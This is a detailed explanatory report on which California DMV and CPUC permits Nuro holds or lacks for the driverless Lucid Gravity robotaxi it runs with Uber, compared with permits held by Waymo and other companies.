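# California permits for the Nuro, Uber and Lucid robotaxi: what is held, what is missing, and how Waymo and others got theirs

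## Two agencies, three companies and the permits between them

On 24 November 2026, the Bay Area companies Nuro, Lucid and Uber announced that they had begun testing a robotaxi on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. The first tests of the car, an electric SUV called the Lucid Gravity, cover Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Employees will be among the first to ride, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*, and the public will follow in the first quarter of 2027, booking through the Uber app. More than 100 Gravitys are taking part, according to Kothari in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*, and the companies plan to charge for the public rides.

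That launch date is later than the partners' original target. When Lucid, Nuro, and Uber announced the partnership in July 2025, they expected to launch in a major US city in 2026. In October 2025 Uber said the service would launch first in the Bay Area, in late 2026, Newsday reported. A June 2026 release from the three companies still put the Bay Area launch "later this year". The new target leaves about four months, at most, between the announcement of driverless tests and the first paid ride. In that time the partners have to finish their engineering and get the permits they lack.

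### Who does what

Nuro describes the arrangement as "Built by Lucid, Driven by Nuro, Available Exclusively on Uber". Nuro supplies the software that drives the car and leads work on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. RTTNews' *Lucid, Nuro, Uber To Launch Premium Robotaxi Program For Global Uber Platform* lists simulation, closed-course testing and supervised road testing as the sources of that evidence. Nuro earlier obtained a California permit for driverless deliveries with a small robot vehicle called the R3.

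Lucid's role continues after it builds the car. According to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026), when the robotaxi slows for a pedestrian, Nuro's system requests a rate of deceleration, and Lucid's vehicle calculates how much should come from the electric drivetrain and how much from the hydraulic brakes.

Uber designs the rider's side of the service and sells the rides. It will also own the fleet, though RTTNews' account of the 2025 agreement allows for "third-party fleet partners" to own and run some of the cars. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Uber has promised to buy at least 35,000 vehicles over six years and has invested $500 million in Lucid and nearly $500 million in Nuro.

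California issues each permit to a particular company, so the division of roles among Nuro, Uber and Lucid has legal consequences. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lists Nuro as the Gravity's "AV Manufacturer", even though Lucid makes the car. Neither Lucid nor Uber appears in the DMV's lists of permit holders. Nuro also holds the project's only known permit for carrying passengers, although Uber will own the cars and take the bookings.

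### Why there are two regulators

A robotaxi in California falls under two existing bodies of law, one about vehicles on the state's roads and another about companies that carry people for money. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers, sets out the division in its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision dated 4 September. The proposal has no legal effect unless the commissioners adopt it, but its opening pages describe law already in force.

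The DMV's authority comes from section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code. Anyone who wants to operate a self-driving vehicle on a public road must first apply to the DMV, and the legislature has told the department to adopt whatever rules it finds necessary for safe operation. A vehicle counts as autonomous if its hardware and software can drive it without a person controlling or monitoring it. Such a vehicle needs the DMV's permission whether it carries passengers or goods.

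Maxwell recalls that Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco streets in December 2016 without permits from the DMV, which ordered them off the road about a week later.

The CPUC gets its authority from the state constitution and the Public Utilities Code. Section 5360 defines a charter-party carrier (TCP, in the commission's abbreviation) as anyone who transports people by motor vehicle for compensation on a public highway, with some exclusions. Section 5381 lets the commission supervise and regulate every such carrier. Neither section depends on whether a human is driving, so the commission licenses robotaxi companies as charter-party carriers and adds permits specific to self-driving cars. It is concerned with passenger safety, consumer protection and the fitness of the company.

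In practice, a company that gives free rides to members of the public still needs a CPUC permit, although the words "for compensation" might suggest otherwise. The commission has had permits specifically for free rides since 2018. When it approved a free driverless service by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, it called the DMV's permit a prerequisite that is "separate and distinct" from its own, and said that carriers of "members of the public" need both. It is less clear whether a company needs a CPUC permit to carry only its own employees.

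A company therefore applies first to the DMV for permission to run the car, then to the CPUC if it wants to carry passengers. Nuro needed only the DMV's permission for its delivery robots, because section 5360 concerns the transport of people. The Gravity robotaxi will carry passengers, so it needs approval from both agencies.

### The vocabulary

A safety driver sits in the driver's seat of a self-driving car, ready to take control. A "driverless" car has no safety driver, though it may carry passengers and be in contact with staff elsewhere. The CPUC requires a link between riders and "remote operators" throughout every ride in its driverless pilot. The commission calls service with a safety driver "drivered", as Inside Global Tech's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* (2022) explains.

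The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of places, road types, speeds, hours and weather in which a self-driving system is approved to drive. Two companies can hold the same permit and have very different ODDs. Early in 2022, the CPUC gave Waymo and Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, the same kind of permit on the same day. According to Inside Global Tech, Cruise could use selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles per hour, while Waymo could operate at any hour in parts of two counties at up to 65. Neither could drive in heavy fog or heavy rain.

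Testing, pilot and deployment are permit stages. Testing is the DMV's term for running vehicles in a manufacturer's test programme, with or without a safety driver. A pilot is the CPUC's counterpart, in which a carrier takes passengers in those test vehicles but may not charge them.

The word "deployment" causes more confusion because both agencies use it. A DMV deployment permit lets a company operate self-driving vehicles outside a test programme, and those vehicles need not be taxis. One of the four holders in November 2026 was the North American research arm of Mercedes-Benz, which had approval for daytime driving on certain freeways and highways at up to 40 miles per hour. A CPUC deployment permit lets a carrier collect fares. A company must already have a DMV deployment permit to get one from the CPUC.

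### The seven permissions

Three of the permissions come from the DMV and four from the CPUC. The CPUC created its two pilot programmes in May 2018 and its two deployment programmes in November 2020, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. Each programme requires a DMV permit. The Drivered Pilot requires the permit for testing with a driver, the Driverless Pilot requires the driverless testing permit, and both deployment programmes, which allow carriers to charge fares, require a deployment permit. Applicants for either driverless programme must also submit a passenger safety plan explaining how they will protect riders when no driver is present.

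The DMV entries below come from the agency's lists as of 17 November 2026, and each row gives the date of its list. The CPUC entries combine an August 2026 copy of the commission's list with announcements and press reports.

| Permission | What it allows | Fares? | Held by Nuro, Lucid or Uber? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV testing permit (with a driver) | Tests on any public road in California with a safety driver | No | Yes: Nuro (list of 23 October 2026) |
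| DMV driverless testing permit | Tests without a safety driver, within a stated ODD | No | Yes: Nuro, for the Lucid Gravity and the R3 (list of 5 November 2026) |
| DMV deployment permit | Operation outside a test programme, within a stated ODD | Only with a CPUC deployment permit as well | Nuro has one, apparently for delivery vehicles; none known for the Gravity (list of 5 November 2026) |
| CPUC Drivered Pilot permit | Passengers in test vehicles with a safety driver | No | Yes: Nuro (announced May 2026) |
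| CPUC Driverless Pilot permit | Passengers in test vehicles without a safety driver | No | No grant known |
| CPUC Drivered Deployment permit | Passenger service with a safety driver | Yes | No grant known |
| CPUC Driverless Deployment permit | Passenger service without a safety driver | Yes | No grant known |

In late October, 26 companies had permission to test with a safety driver. In early November, six could test without one: Nuro, Waymo, Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi company), WeRide, Tensor and AutoMo. Nuro's driverless entry lists the Gravity and covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties. All four cities in the November announcement are in Santa Clara County.

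Nuro is one of four companies on the DMV's list of deployment permit holders, for the same two counties, but its permit does not appear to cover the Gravity robotaxi. The entry names no vehicle and gives speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour, whereas the Gravity's testing permit allows 45. Nuro was also on the list by 30 September 2021, nearly four years before the partnership with Lucid and Uber, according to a copy posted in the forum thread *Has Tesla even applied for a permit to test driverless cars*.

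The entry on the DMV's current list is most likely Nuro's old delivery permit, though the list alone does not confirm this. Press reports from 2026 also support this reading. Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads* describes Nuro's earlier California permit as one for deliveries with the R3. After the DMV added the Gravity to the driverless testing permit that spring, Electrek reported that Nuro still needed a DMV deployment permit before Uber could offer paid driverless rides, and had not yet applied for one.

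The public record is worse for the CPUC rows. The August copy of CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* still lists Cruise's suspended permits. It has no entry for Nuro, which had announced its Drivered Pilot permit three months earlier, so a company's absence from the list is weak evidence that it lacks a permit.

Awan (2026), reporting the May announcement, wrote that the new permit lets Nuro carry passengers in test vehicles with a safety driver on board, and that Nuro's permits at that point did not authorise paid rides. Nuro could test cars with the driver's seat empty under a separate permit, but the two permits together did not allow it to carry members of the public that way. That requires a Driverless Pilot permit. Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service* reports Nuro's statement that it was one of five companies in California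 with both permits.

The three "no grant known" entries are not equally certain. The Driverless Pilot is the least certain, since Nuro already has the DMV permit that programme requires and could have applied at any time since the spring. The entries for the two fare-charging permits are more certain because both permits depend on DMV deployment authority, which the Gravity does not appear to have. The Driverless Deployment permit also requires a formal request, called a Tier 3 advice letter, and a vote by the commissioners. The CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* lists the progress of these requests, along with protests and replies, so an approval would be hard to miss.

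In principle, the partners could charge fares sooner by putting safety drivers back in the cars. The CPUC (2022) lets a carrier with a Drivered Pilot permit in good standing ask to convert it into a Drivered Deployment permit, which is how Waymo and Cruise obtained theirs. Nuro could then delay its Driverless Deployment application, but the conversion would still require a valid deployment permit from the DMV.

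As of early December 2026, California allows Nuro to test the Gravity with no one in the driver's seat, and to carry passengers free of charge when a safety driver is on board. No known permit allows Nuro, Lucid or Uber to charge for a driverless ride in the Gravity. Faisal calls the November tests the last major milestone before the service opens to paying riders. That may be a fair description of the engineering, but it leaves out the two agencies that issue the permits.

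## Driving with an empty driver's seat: the DMV driverless testing permit

Nuro could begin the November tests because it holds a DMV driverless testing permit that names the Lucid Gravity. The rules for that permit are in Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations, starting at section 227.00. The DMV rewrote them in April 2026, and its *Order to Adopt* contains the new text.

### What counts as driverless testing

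Under these rules, testing means that a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees operate an autonomous vehicle on public roads to assess, demonstrate and validate its driving system. A company that installs self-driving technology in someone else's car counts as a manufacturer, so Nuro can hold the permit for a car that Lucid builds.

The DMV issues two testing permits, and only the ordinary one requires a safety driver. Under the 2026 rules, a test in a Gravity with an engineer in the back and nobody in the driver's seat would still count as driverless. The earlier version of the California Code of Regulations' *Manufacturer's Permit to Test Autonomous Vehicles That Do Not Require a Driver* (2024) referred to vehicles that could operate without a driver anywhere "inside the vehicle".

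A company needs both the driverless testing permit and the permit for testing with a safety driver to test without a driver. Nuro could not keep its driverless permit if the other one lapsed. Neither permit covers paid rides or operation outside a test programme.

### What an applicant has to show

A first-time applicant must have driven 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver throughout the intended ODD, and must describe its safety case. It must also submit the miles each vehicle has driven, the past year's system failures and their causes, the collision reports it sent to the federal road safety regulator, and a record of sudden braking events. Before using public roads, it must have tested the vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble each ODD as closely as practicable.

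The company must show that it could pay $5 million in damages for injury, death or damage to property. It can do this with insurance, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance. The application fee is $3,600 for up to ten vehicles, plus $50 for each further batch of up to ten.

Several requirements concern the people who support the car remotely. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) had a single category of "remote operator", who might or might not be able to drive the car. The 2026 rules split this role into remote assistants, who can give the car information or a new goal but do not drive it, and remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate in real time. Remote drivers need their own DMV permit and a good driving record, with no drink-driving conviction in the previous ten years. Assistants need an ordinary driving licence and training for the kinds of request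 they handle. Both must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop.

A car with no one in the driver's seat needs a communication link to report its location and status and to receive help. The applicant certifies that it monitors the link continuously, using a redundant network, and explains what happens if the connection fails. A car designed for passengers also needs a way for them to talk to the support staff.

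Before testing, the company must give cities and counties written notice of the ODD, every public road it will use, the start date, the days and hours of testing, the number and type of vehicles, and a contact person. The rule requires only notice and gives cities no veto.

Police and fire crews get more detailed information in a First Responder Interaction Plan. It explains how to approach the car, tell whether it is driving itself, disconnect its power, check for passengers and move it out of traffic. It also marks any parts of the car's body that rescuers should not cut. The company must give local police and fire agencies the plan's web address at least ten business days before testing starts, and must offer them regular training.

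Since 1 July 2026, applicants must also certify that staff will answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds. Under another new rule, emergency officials can close an area to self-driving cars by sending the company an electronic message. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents both measures as ways to keep the cars from obstructing emergency work.

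Much of the application consists of the company's own certifications. The DMV can ask for more data and consult outside experts about the safety case, but section 227.42, which governs the driverless permit, includes no driving test by the department. The DMV has ten business days to tell an applicant whether the paperwork is complete, but the rules set no deadline for the review that follows.

### From delivery robots to the Gravity

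Nuro got its first driverless testing permit in April 2020, for small delivery vehicles. It was the second company to receive one, after Waymo, according to techyes' *Nuro driverless car test california dmv delivery*. The vehicles could travel at no more than 25 mph, in fair weather, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph.

The permit had expanded by March 2025, when California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) listed two Nuro vehicle models. The permit allowed the R2 to drive at 25 to 35 mph in ten cities on the Peninsula and in Silicon Valley. The newer R3 could drive at up to 45 mph, but only in Los Altos, Menlo Park, Mountain View and Palo Alto. Both could drive at any hour, in light rain and in light to moderate fog.

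Nuro scrapped the delivery programme when it turned to licensing its technology, according to TechCrunch's *Nuro receives driverless testing permit ahead of Uber robotaxi service launch*. It kept the permit, which the DMV amended in spring 2026 to add the Gravity.

Press accounts disagree about when the permit was granted. Kothari's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For* and Future Transport News say April, while Faisal says May. Most likely, the DMV amended the permit in April and the news came out in May. The department told TechCrunch on 5 May that it had modified the permit, but that does not establish when it did so.

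The DMV's new rules, approved on 28 April, require a company that adds a new model to a driverless permit to have driven at least 25,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver throughout the ODD. If the DMV amended Nuro's permit in April, it most likely did so under the earlier rules, so the permit does not prove that the Gravity had covered 25,000 miles by then.

Besides naming a different car, the current entry drops the R2 that was listed in March 2025 and replaces the named cities with two whole counties. The two lists do not show whether the same amendment changed the car and expanded the area. The Gravity has the same speed, hours and weather limits that the R3 had.

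Nothing suggests the DMV has changed the Gravity's limits since. In May, Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis* gave the same counties, speed and hours as the DMV's list of 5 November, and Kothari gave the same weather conditions.

### Where and when the car may drive itself

California DMV's list sets these limits for the Gravity without a safety driver:

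- **Area:** Santa Clara and San Mateo counties
- **Hours:** all times of day and night
- **Speed:** 45 mph
- **Road surface:** dry or wet pavement or asphalt
- **Weather:** conditions including light rain and light to moderate fog

San Francisco is outside the ODD because the city is a county of its own. The headline of *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (Moon, 2026) places the tests "in San Francisco", presumably as shorthand for the Bay Area. A Gravity with a safety driver may use any public road in the state, so seeing one in San Francisco does not mean that Nuro has violated its permit. If the car were driving there with an empty driver's seat, the DMV would have grounds to suspend the permit.

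The partners plan to add more Bay Area cities in 2027. San Jose and Redwood City are already inside the approved counties, but Nuro would have to apply for a permit change to add San Francisco or Oakland. It would need to complete 25,000 supervised autonomous miles throughout the operational design domain (ODD) and notify the local authorities in the added area.

It is less clear whether the permit covers freeways, because Nuro's entry on the DMV's list does not mention road types, though the company must have described them in its application. The 45 mph limit rules out normal freeway driving, where traffic commonly moves at 65. The rules require an application to add a new type of road or to raise the maximum speed by more than 15 mph, as going from 45 to 65 would. The wording arguably allows a smaller increase, say to 55, without that application, but driving outside the approved ODD is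 still a ground for suspension.

The approved conditions exclude heavy rain but include roads still wet from an earlier downpour. A shower that gets heavier during a trip is harder to deal with. Nuro has to tell the DMV how the car detects weather it cannot handle and how it then reaches a "minimal risk condition", the rules' term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The DMV's list does not define where light rain ends. That boundary will matter this winter because the Bay Area's rainy season covers the months between the first driverless tests and the planned launch.

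Nuro's permit allows it to test driverless cars in Sunnyvale, Santa Clara County, at any hour if the weather is suitable and the car stays within 45 mph. AutoMo, another permit holder, can test there only between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., and only north of El Camino Real.

### How the other permits compare

The six companies with driverless testing permits have very different limits. The table uses the California DMV's list of 5 November 2026 for AutoMo, Nuro, Tensor and WeRide, and its March 2025 list for Waymo and Zoox. The limits for Waymo and Zoox may have changed since then.

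| Company | Area | Hours | Weather | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMo | Parts of San Francisco; Sunnyvale north of El Camino Real | Any hour in San Francisco; 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. in Sunnyvale | Clear, light rain and fog | 35 mph in San Francisco; 45 mph in Sunnyvale |
| Nuro (Gravity and R3) | Santa Clara and San Mateo counties | Any hour | Light rain, light to moderate fog | 45 mph |
| Tensor | San Jose | Any hour | Mild and clear, light precipitation | 45 mph |
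| WeRide | San Jose and Santa Clara | Daytime | Clear or cloudy, light rain | 50 mph |
| Waymo (March 2025) | All or parts of many cities in Santa Clara, San Mateo, San Francisco and Los Angeles counties | Any hour | All conditions | All speeds |
| Zoox (March 2025) | Foster City; part of San Francisco's South of Market district | Any hour | Clear, light rain and fog | 40 mph in Foster City; 45 mph in San Francisco |

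Nuro's area is large for this group, but its limits on weather and speed are typical. By 2025, Waymo had no weather or speed restrictions.

The list of driverless permit holders has barely changed since March 2025, when it also had six companies, including Apollo Autonomous Driving and AutoX. AutoMo's current limits match Apollo's, and Tensor's match AutoX's, so these are probably the same operations under new names. If so, no newcomer has obtained a driverless testing permit in about 20 months. The number of companies permitted to test with a safety driver has fallen from 65 in April 2020 to 26 in October 2026.

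### Seven months of preparation

In May, Nuro told TechCrunch that it was not quite ready to use its amended permit and expected to begin driverless tests later in the year. The tests began about seven months after the amendment.

The work had started before the DMV amended the permit. Lucid delivered the first test cars in September 2025, and staff were still driving them manually in late October, according to Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). Autonomous road tests with safety drivers began in the Bay Area in December, according to Chowdhry's *Lucid, Nuro, And Uber Unveil Global Robotaxi, Begin Autonomous Road Testing* (2026). Nuro later extended the tests to Houston, where the cars still have safety drivers.

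Faisal describes the supervised tests as running around the clock. Nuro also ran large-scale simulations and tested the car without a driver on a closed course in Las Vegas. The closed-course tests included encounters with pedestrians and cases where another road user failed to give way.

The test fleet grew over the same period, though the companies' counts do not match. In April, Nuro said its engineering fleet had nearly 100 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Uber begins early test rides of Lucid Gravity robotaxis*. In early May, Lucid said it had delivered 75. Kothari reported that by November more than 100 cars were taking part, all with newer hardware and software than in the previous phase.

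Those upgrades make the evidence from earlier testing harder to interpret, because at least some of the supervised miles came from an older version of the car. Nuro must tell the DMV each test vehicle's software version when it applies for the permit. But section 227.42 does not list hardware or software upgrades among the changes that require a new application.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the Gravity performed in this testing. The November reports by Maxwell, Kothari and GeekRadar describe the programme but give no figures for mileage, collisions or disengagements, which are moments when the self-driving system stops driving, often because the safety driver takes over.

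The DMV's new rules should produce more regular data. Companies must now report each month on the times a safety driver took over because of a system failure. The count excludes takeovers made out of caution when nothing has malfunctioned, so a low figure would not necessarily mean few takeovers.

With no driver to take over, companies must instead report "vehicle immobilizations", cases where a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Each report gives the time, coordinates and vehicle identification number. Nuro's report for November, the first to cover the Gravity's driverless tests, is due on 15 December 2026.

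## Carrying people without charging them: employees, guests and the CPUC pilots

The partners' next step is to put riders in the driverless Gravity. Nuro's DMV permit is enough to carry some riders, but Nuro also needs a CPUC permit to carry others, even for free. Who falls into each group depends on how each agency defines a passenger, and those definitions are least settled for employees, whom the partners plan to carry first.

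### When a rider becomes a passenger

The DMV mainly restricts payment for rides in test cars. Under the rules that took effect in April 2018, a member of the public may ride in a test car and may summon it or enter a destination, but the passenger must pay no fee and the manufacturer must receive no compensation for the ride. If the car is driverless and the passenger is not the manufacturer's employee, contractor or designee, the manufacturer must also disclose whether it collects personal information and how it will use that information. The DMV may have changed this wording when it rewrote the rules in April 2026, but its testing permits still do not cover paid rides.

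The CPUC counts free test rides as transport "for compensation", which brings them under its authority. General Motors and Cruise argued in a 2017 petition that the commission had no jurisdiction over cars still in the DMV's testing phase, partly because the DMV barred companies from taking payment. The commission disagreed, and the revised draft of its *Decision Authorizing a Pilot Test Program for Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2018), which went to a vote on 31 May that year, explains why. The commission had long held that a business carries people for compensation if it gains a business benefit from the trip, and it cited a 1964 case involving a skating rink. A robotaxi company that gives free rides benefits from rider feedback and publicity.

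The two agencies must therefore use "compensation" differently. The DMV's rules expressly allow members of the public to take free test rides, but hardly any could lawfully do so if the DMV counted feedback and publicity as compensation. The DMV's 2018 rules did not define the word, but it presumably refers to payment. On that reading, Uber could not pay Nuro a fee for each test trip, even if the rider paid nothing, though no such payment is known.

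The 2018 decision requires a permit to carry "any member of the public, including journalists and potential investors". CPUC's *Application Instructions and Information* (2018), a staff guide for companies seeking pilot permits, defines members of the public more exactly as people who are not employees, contractors or designees of the self-driving car's manufacturer.

A Nuro engineer riding in a Gravity is therefore not a member of the public, but a friend who comes along is, so Nuro needs a CPUC permit for that trip.

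### What the two pilots require

Under the 2018 decision, D.18-05-043, a company needs separate charter-party carrier permits for the Drivered Pilot and the Driverless Pilot. For each, it must hold the matching DMV testing permit and certify that it complies with the DMV's rules. It can reuse the proof of financial responsibility that it gave the DMV. In 2018 the application fee was $1,000, and permits lasted three years.

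An applicant must also attest that a car representative of the fleet and its technology has operated on California roads for at least 30 days since the DMV granted the relevant testing permit. The attestation includes the date operations began, the location, the hours driven each day, the type of surroundings and a map of the ODD. The commission wanted each fleet to gain experience on the state's roads before it carried passengers.

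Before each ride, the company must tell the passenger that the trip is part of a pilot, show a photograph of the vehicle and get explicit consent. It must also send the CPUC data every quarter. The original reports covered miles driven with passengers, miles driven to reach them, waiting time between trips, the number of people in the car and requests for accessible vehicles. The commission adopted new reporting requirements for both pilots in November 2024.

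The Driverless Pilot has additional conditions:

- Only adults may book a ride.
- Separate parties may not share a car.
- The company must record every conversation between passengers and remote staff, and keep the recordings for a year.
- Remote staff who can drive the car must meet the commission's requirements for charter-party drivers, including drug and alcohol testing.
- If another company employs those remote drivers, it needs a charter-party permit of its own.

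The passenger safety plan is a later addition, from the commission's 2020 decision on fare-charging services.

Waymo asked the commission in 2018 to exempt companies with a DMV deployment permit from the pilots' ban on fares. The commission refused, partly because free rides would show the public that the service was experimental and encourage passengers to give feedback. A DMV deployment permit would therefore not allow a pilot using the Gravity to charge fares.

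### What Nuro's permit allows

Nuro applied to the CPUC on 9 April 2026 and received its permit on 7 May. CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2026) authorises the company to take part only in the Drivered Pilot. The person driving or operating the car on a passenger trip must hold a DMV test operator permit, so the permit does not cover a Gravity with an empty driver's seat. It also bars monetary compensation. Nuro acknowledged both limits when it announced the permit on 8 May. Nuro needs an airport's consent to operate there. The permit expires on 7 May 2029.

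The pilot fleet includes Toyota Priuses with commercial registration and Lucid Gravitys with manufacturer's plates (Nuro, 2026). Charter-party vehicles normally need commercial registration, so Nuro asked the commission for an exemption. It argued that the plates would be the only operational difference between the two models and promised that a trained safety driver would supervise every passenger trip.

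The commission granted the exemption on 7 May 2026 for 12 months or the length of the pilot, whichever is shorter. Unless the commission extends it, Nuro must register the Gravitys commercially by May 2027 to keep them in the pilot. It must do so sooner to use them in a full commercial service, because manufacturer's plates are meant only for limited testing and demonstration.

### Whether Nuro has a Driverless Pilot permit

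As of early December 2026, Nuro is not known to have applied for or received a CPUC permit for driverless ride-hailing. Electrek reported on 8 May that it had not yet applied. The commission's list shows active Driverless Pilot permits for Waymo and Zoox, but it is too out of date to rule out a grant to Nuro.

The 30-day requirement is better evidence that Nuro does not yet have the permit. Nuro has had DMV permission to test the Gravity without a driver since the spring, but permission alone does not count as road experience. The 2018 decision refers to 30 days of "permitted driverless AV operation", which appears to exclude the months when the Gravity had a safety driver. Nuro's earlier experience with delivery robots probably does not count either, because the test vehicle must represent the fleet that will carry passengers.

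If the driverless tests began close to the announcement on 24 November, Nuro will reach 30 days of testing around Christmas. The guide gives a typical processing time of three to six weeks for a careful applicant. On that schedule, Nuro could receive a Driverless Pilot permit between mid-January and early February 2027. The permit could take longer, because the guide's estimate dates from 2018, before the commission required passenger safety plans.

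With that permit, the partners could open the driverless Gravity to the public in the first quarter without waiting for a DMV deployment permit, but only if the rides were free.

### Are Uber's employees members of the public?

Selected Uber employees have been riding in the Gravity since April 2026. TechCrunch's *Uber and Nuro begin testing premium robotaxi service in San Francisco* reported that they could request a car through the Uber app. The car drove itself with a safety operator behind the wheel. Nuro used the rides to see how the driving system, the vehicle and the passenger experience worked together, and to test pick-ups and drop-offs.

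Those rides began one to five weeks before Nuro received its CPUC permit. A pending application does not authorise a company to carry passengers, so the early rides were lawful only if they needed no CPUC permit.

The closest precedent is Zoox, which carried its own employees in a driverless vehicle on public roads in Foster City in 2023. Zoox developed both the vehicle and its driving system, so the riders fit the CPUC guide's exclusion for the manufacturer's employees. By the same reasoning, the exclusion covers Nuro's staff in a driverless Gravity, because the DMV lists Nuro as the manufacturer. It does not clearly cover Uber's staff, who work for another company.

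The rules for Uber's staff can plausibly be read in two ways. On the first reading, the staff are Nuro's "designees", because Nuro and Uber selected them to help test the service and their reactions are part of what Nuro is testing. The DMV's 2018 privacy rule supports this reading. It exempts the manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees from the disclosures owed to other passengers, which suggests that a designee can be a passenger. If Uber's staff are designees, the DMV's permits are enough.

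On the second reading, Uber's staff are members of the public, and Nuro needs a CPUC permit to carry them. They do not work for Nuro, and Uber is Nuro's customer, not its contractor. The DMV's 2018 rules also use "designee" for people the manufacturer certifies as test drivers, a much more specific role than hailing a car through an app. The commission requires a permit to carry even potential investors, so a connection to the project, such as Uber's existing investment in Nuro, is not enough to exempt someone.

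The second reading fits the texts better, though the commission has not publicly settled the point. It issued Nuro's permit after the April rides had begun and is not known to have objected to them. This is weak evidence for the first reading, because the commission may not have considered the question.

Since 7 May, the question has not mattered for rides with a safety driver, because Nuro's Drivered Pilot permit covers them on either reading. It will matter again when rides begin without one. Faisal reports that Uber employees will soon take fully driverless rides, while GeekRadar mentions employees without saying whose. If Uber's staff ride before Nuro has a Driverless Pilot permit, the partners will rely on the first reading. Starting with Nuro's own staff would avoid the problem. Lucid's employees would raise the same question as Uber's, because the DMV does not list Lucid as the manufacturer.

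The table applies these rules to five possible riders in a Gravity.

| Rider | DMV permission | CPUC permission | Does Nuro have both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Nuro employee in a driverless car | Driverless testing permit | None, under the 2018 guide | Yes; only the DMV permit is needed |
| An Uber employee who hails a free driverless car through the app | Driverless testing permit | Unsettled: none if the rider is Nuro's designee, otherwise a Driverless Pilot permit | DMV yes; no CPUC Driverless Pilot grant known |
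| An invited member of the public, riding free with a safety driver | Testing permit (with a driver) | Drivered Pilot permit | Yes |
| The same person, riding free without a safety driver | Driverless testing permit | Driverless Pilot permit | DMV yes; no CPUC grant known |
| The same person, paying for a driverless ride | Deployment permit covering the Gravity | Driverless Deployment permit | Neither is known |

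### Proposed changes to the pilots

The CPUC may change several of the pilot rules as part of a wider review of robotaxi regulation. Its proposed decision of 4 September 2026 could have gone to a vote as early as 8 October, but no adopted version is known.

One CPUC proposal would make companies in the Driverless Pilot publish their ODDs. The CPUC now publishes ODDs only for companies with Driverless Deployment permits, although the DMV posts basic limits for driverless testing. Companies would have to provide a map, a list of cities or counties, and the permitted hours, weather, speeds and types of road. They would have to submit any update within one business day of the DMV approving a change.

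Publishing Nuro's operational design domain (ODD) would show whether the Gravity's driverless ODD includes freeways, which the DMV's list leaves unclear. Tesla objected that ODDs contain trade secrets, while Waymo and Zoox argued that the DMV already collects the information. Several cities, airports and transport agencies wanted more disclosure. The commission proposed to publish the general limits but not the technical information behind them.

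The proposal would also let a company expand its ODD without repeating the 30-day attestation. Los Angeles's transport department wanted a new attestation for some changes, such as adding freeways. Waymo and Zoox objected, and the commission agreed with them, reasoning that an existing operator already has road experience. If Nuro joined the Driverless Pilot and the DMV later approved San Francisco, Nuro would not have to wait another 30 days before carrying passengers there.

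The airport proposal is harder to compare with the current rules. The 2018 guide prohibits driverless pilot trips to, from or within an airport unless the airport has expressly agreed. The 2026 proposal describes driverless airport service as currently prohibited in the pilot and does not mention that exception. The commission may have tightened the rule since 2018, or its staff may have applied it more strictly than the guide suggests.

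Under the new proposal, a company would need written approval from CPUC staff to serve an airport in the Driverless Pilot. It would have to submit the airport's written permission, evidence that its DMV-approved ODD covers the area, and a passenger safety plan updated for the airport's risks. For each later airport, the company could attest that its existing safety plan covers the risks. San Francisco's taxi workers' alliance wanted a moratorium on commercial robotaxi service at airports until the commission resolved the main issues in its review.

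The change could matter to the Gravity service because Nuro's driverless testing area includes San Mateo County, where San Francisco International Airport is, and Santa Clara County, where San Jose's airport is. Nuro would still need a Driverless Pilot permit and each airport's consent, and the car would have to reach the terminals within its 45 mph limit.

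## Leaving the test programme: the DMV deployment permit

Nuro's testing permits can support only free rides in the Gravity. Before the partners can charge fares, the DMV must approve the car for deployment, meaning operation outside a test programme.

Companies seek deployment permits for different reasons. Mercedes-Benz got one in June 2023 so that it could sell or lease its cars to the public (California DMV, 2023). Robotaxi companies want one mainly because it ends the DMV's ban on charging fares, as California DMV (2021) explained when it gave permits to Cruise and Waymo in September 2021.

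### How deployment differs from testing

| | Driverless testing | Driverless deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Assessing, demonstrating and validating the driving system | Any lawful use, including a commercial service |
| Fares | Prohibited | Allowed, with a CPUC deployment permit as well |
| Length of permit | Two years, renewable | No expiry date |
| Miles required for a first permit | 50,000 with a safety driver | 50,000 more without one |
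| Regular reports to the DMV | Monthly | Quarterly |

The California DMV's deployment rules require an applicant to certify that the car's design prevents it from driving itself outside its ODD. For example, a Gravity approved only for two other counties would have to be unable to drive itself into San Francisco. The company must also update the driving system by the date any change in traffic law takes effect, and keep its maps current as roads change.

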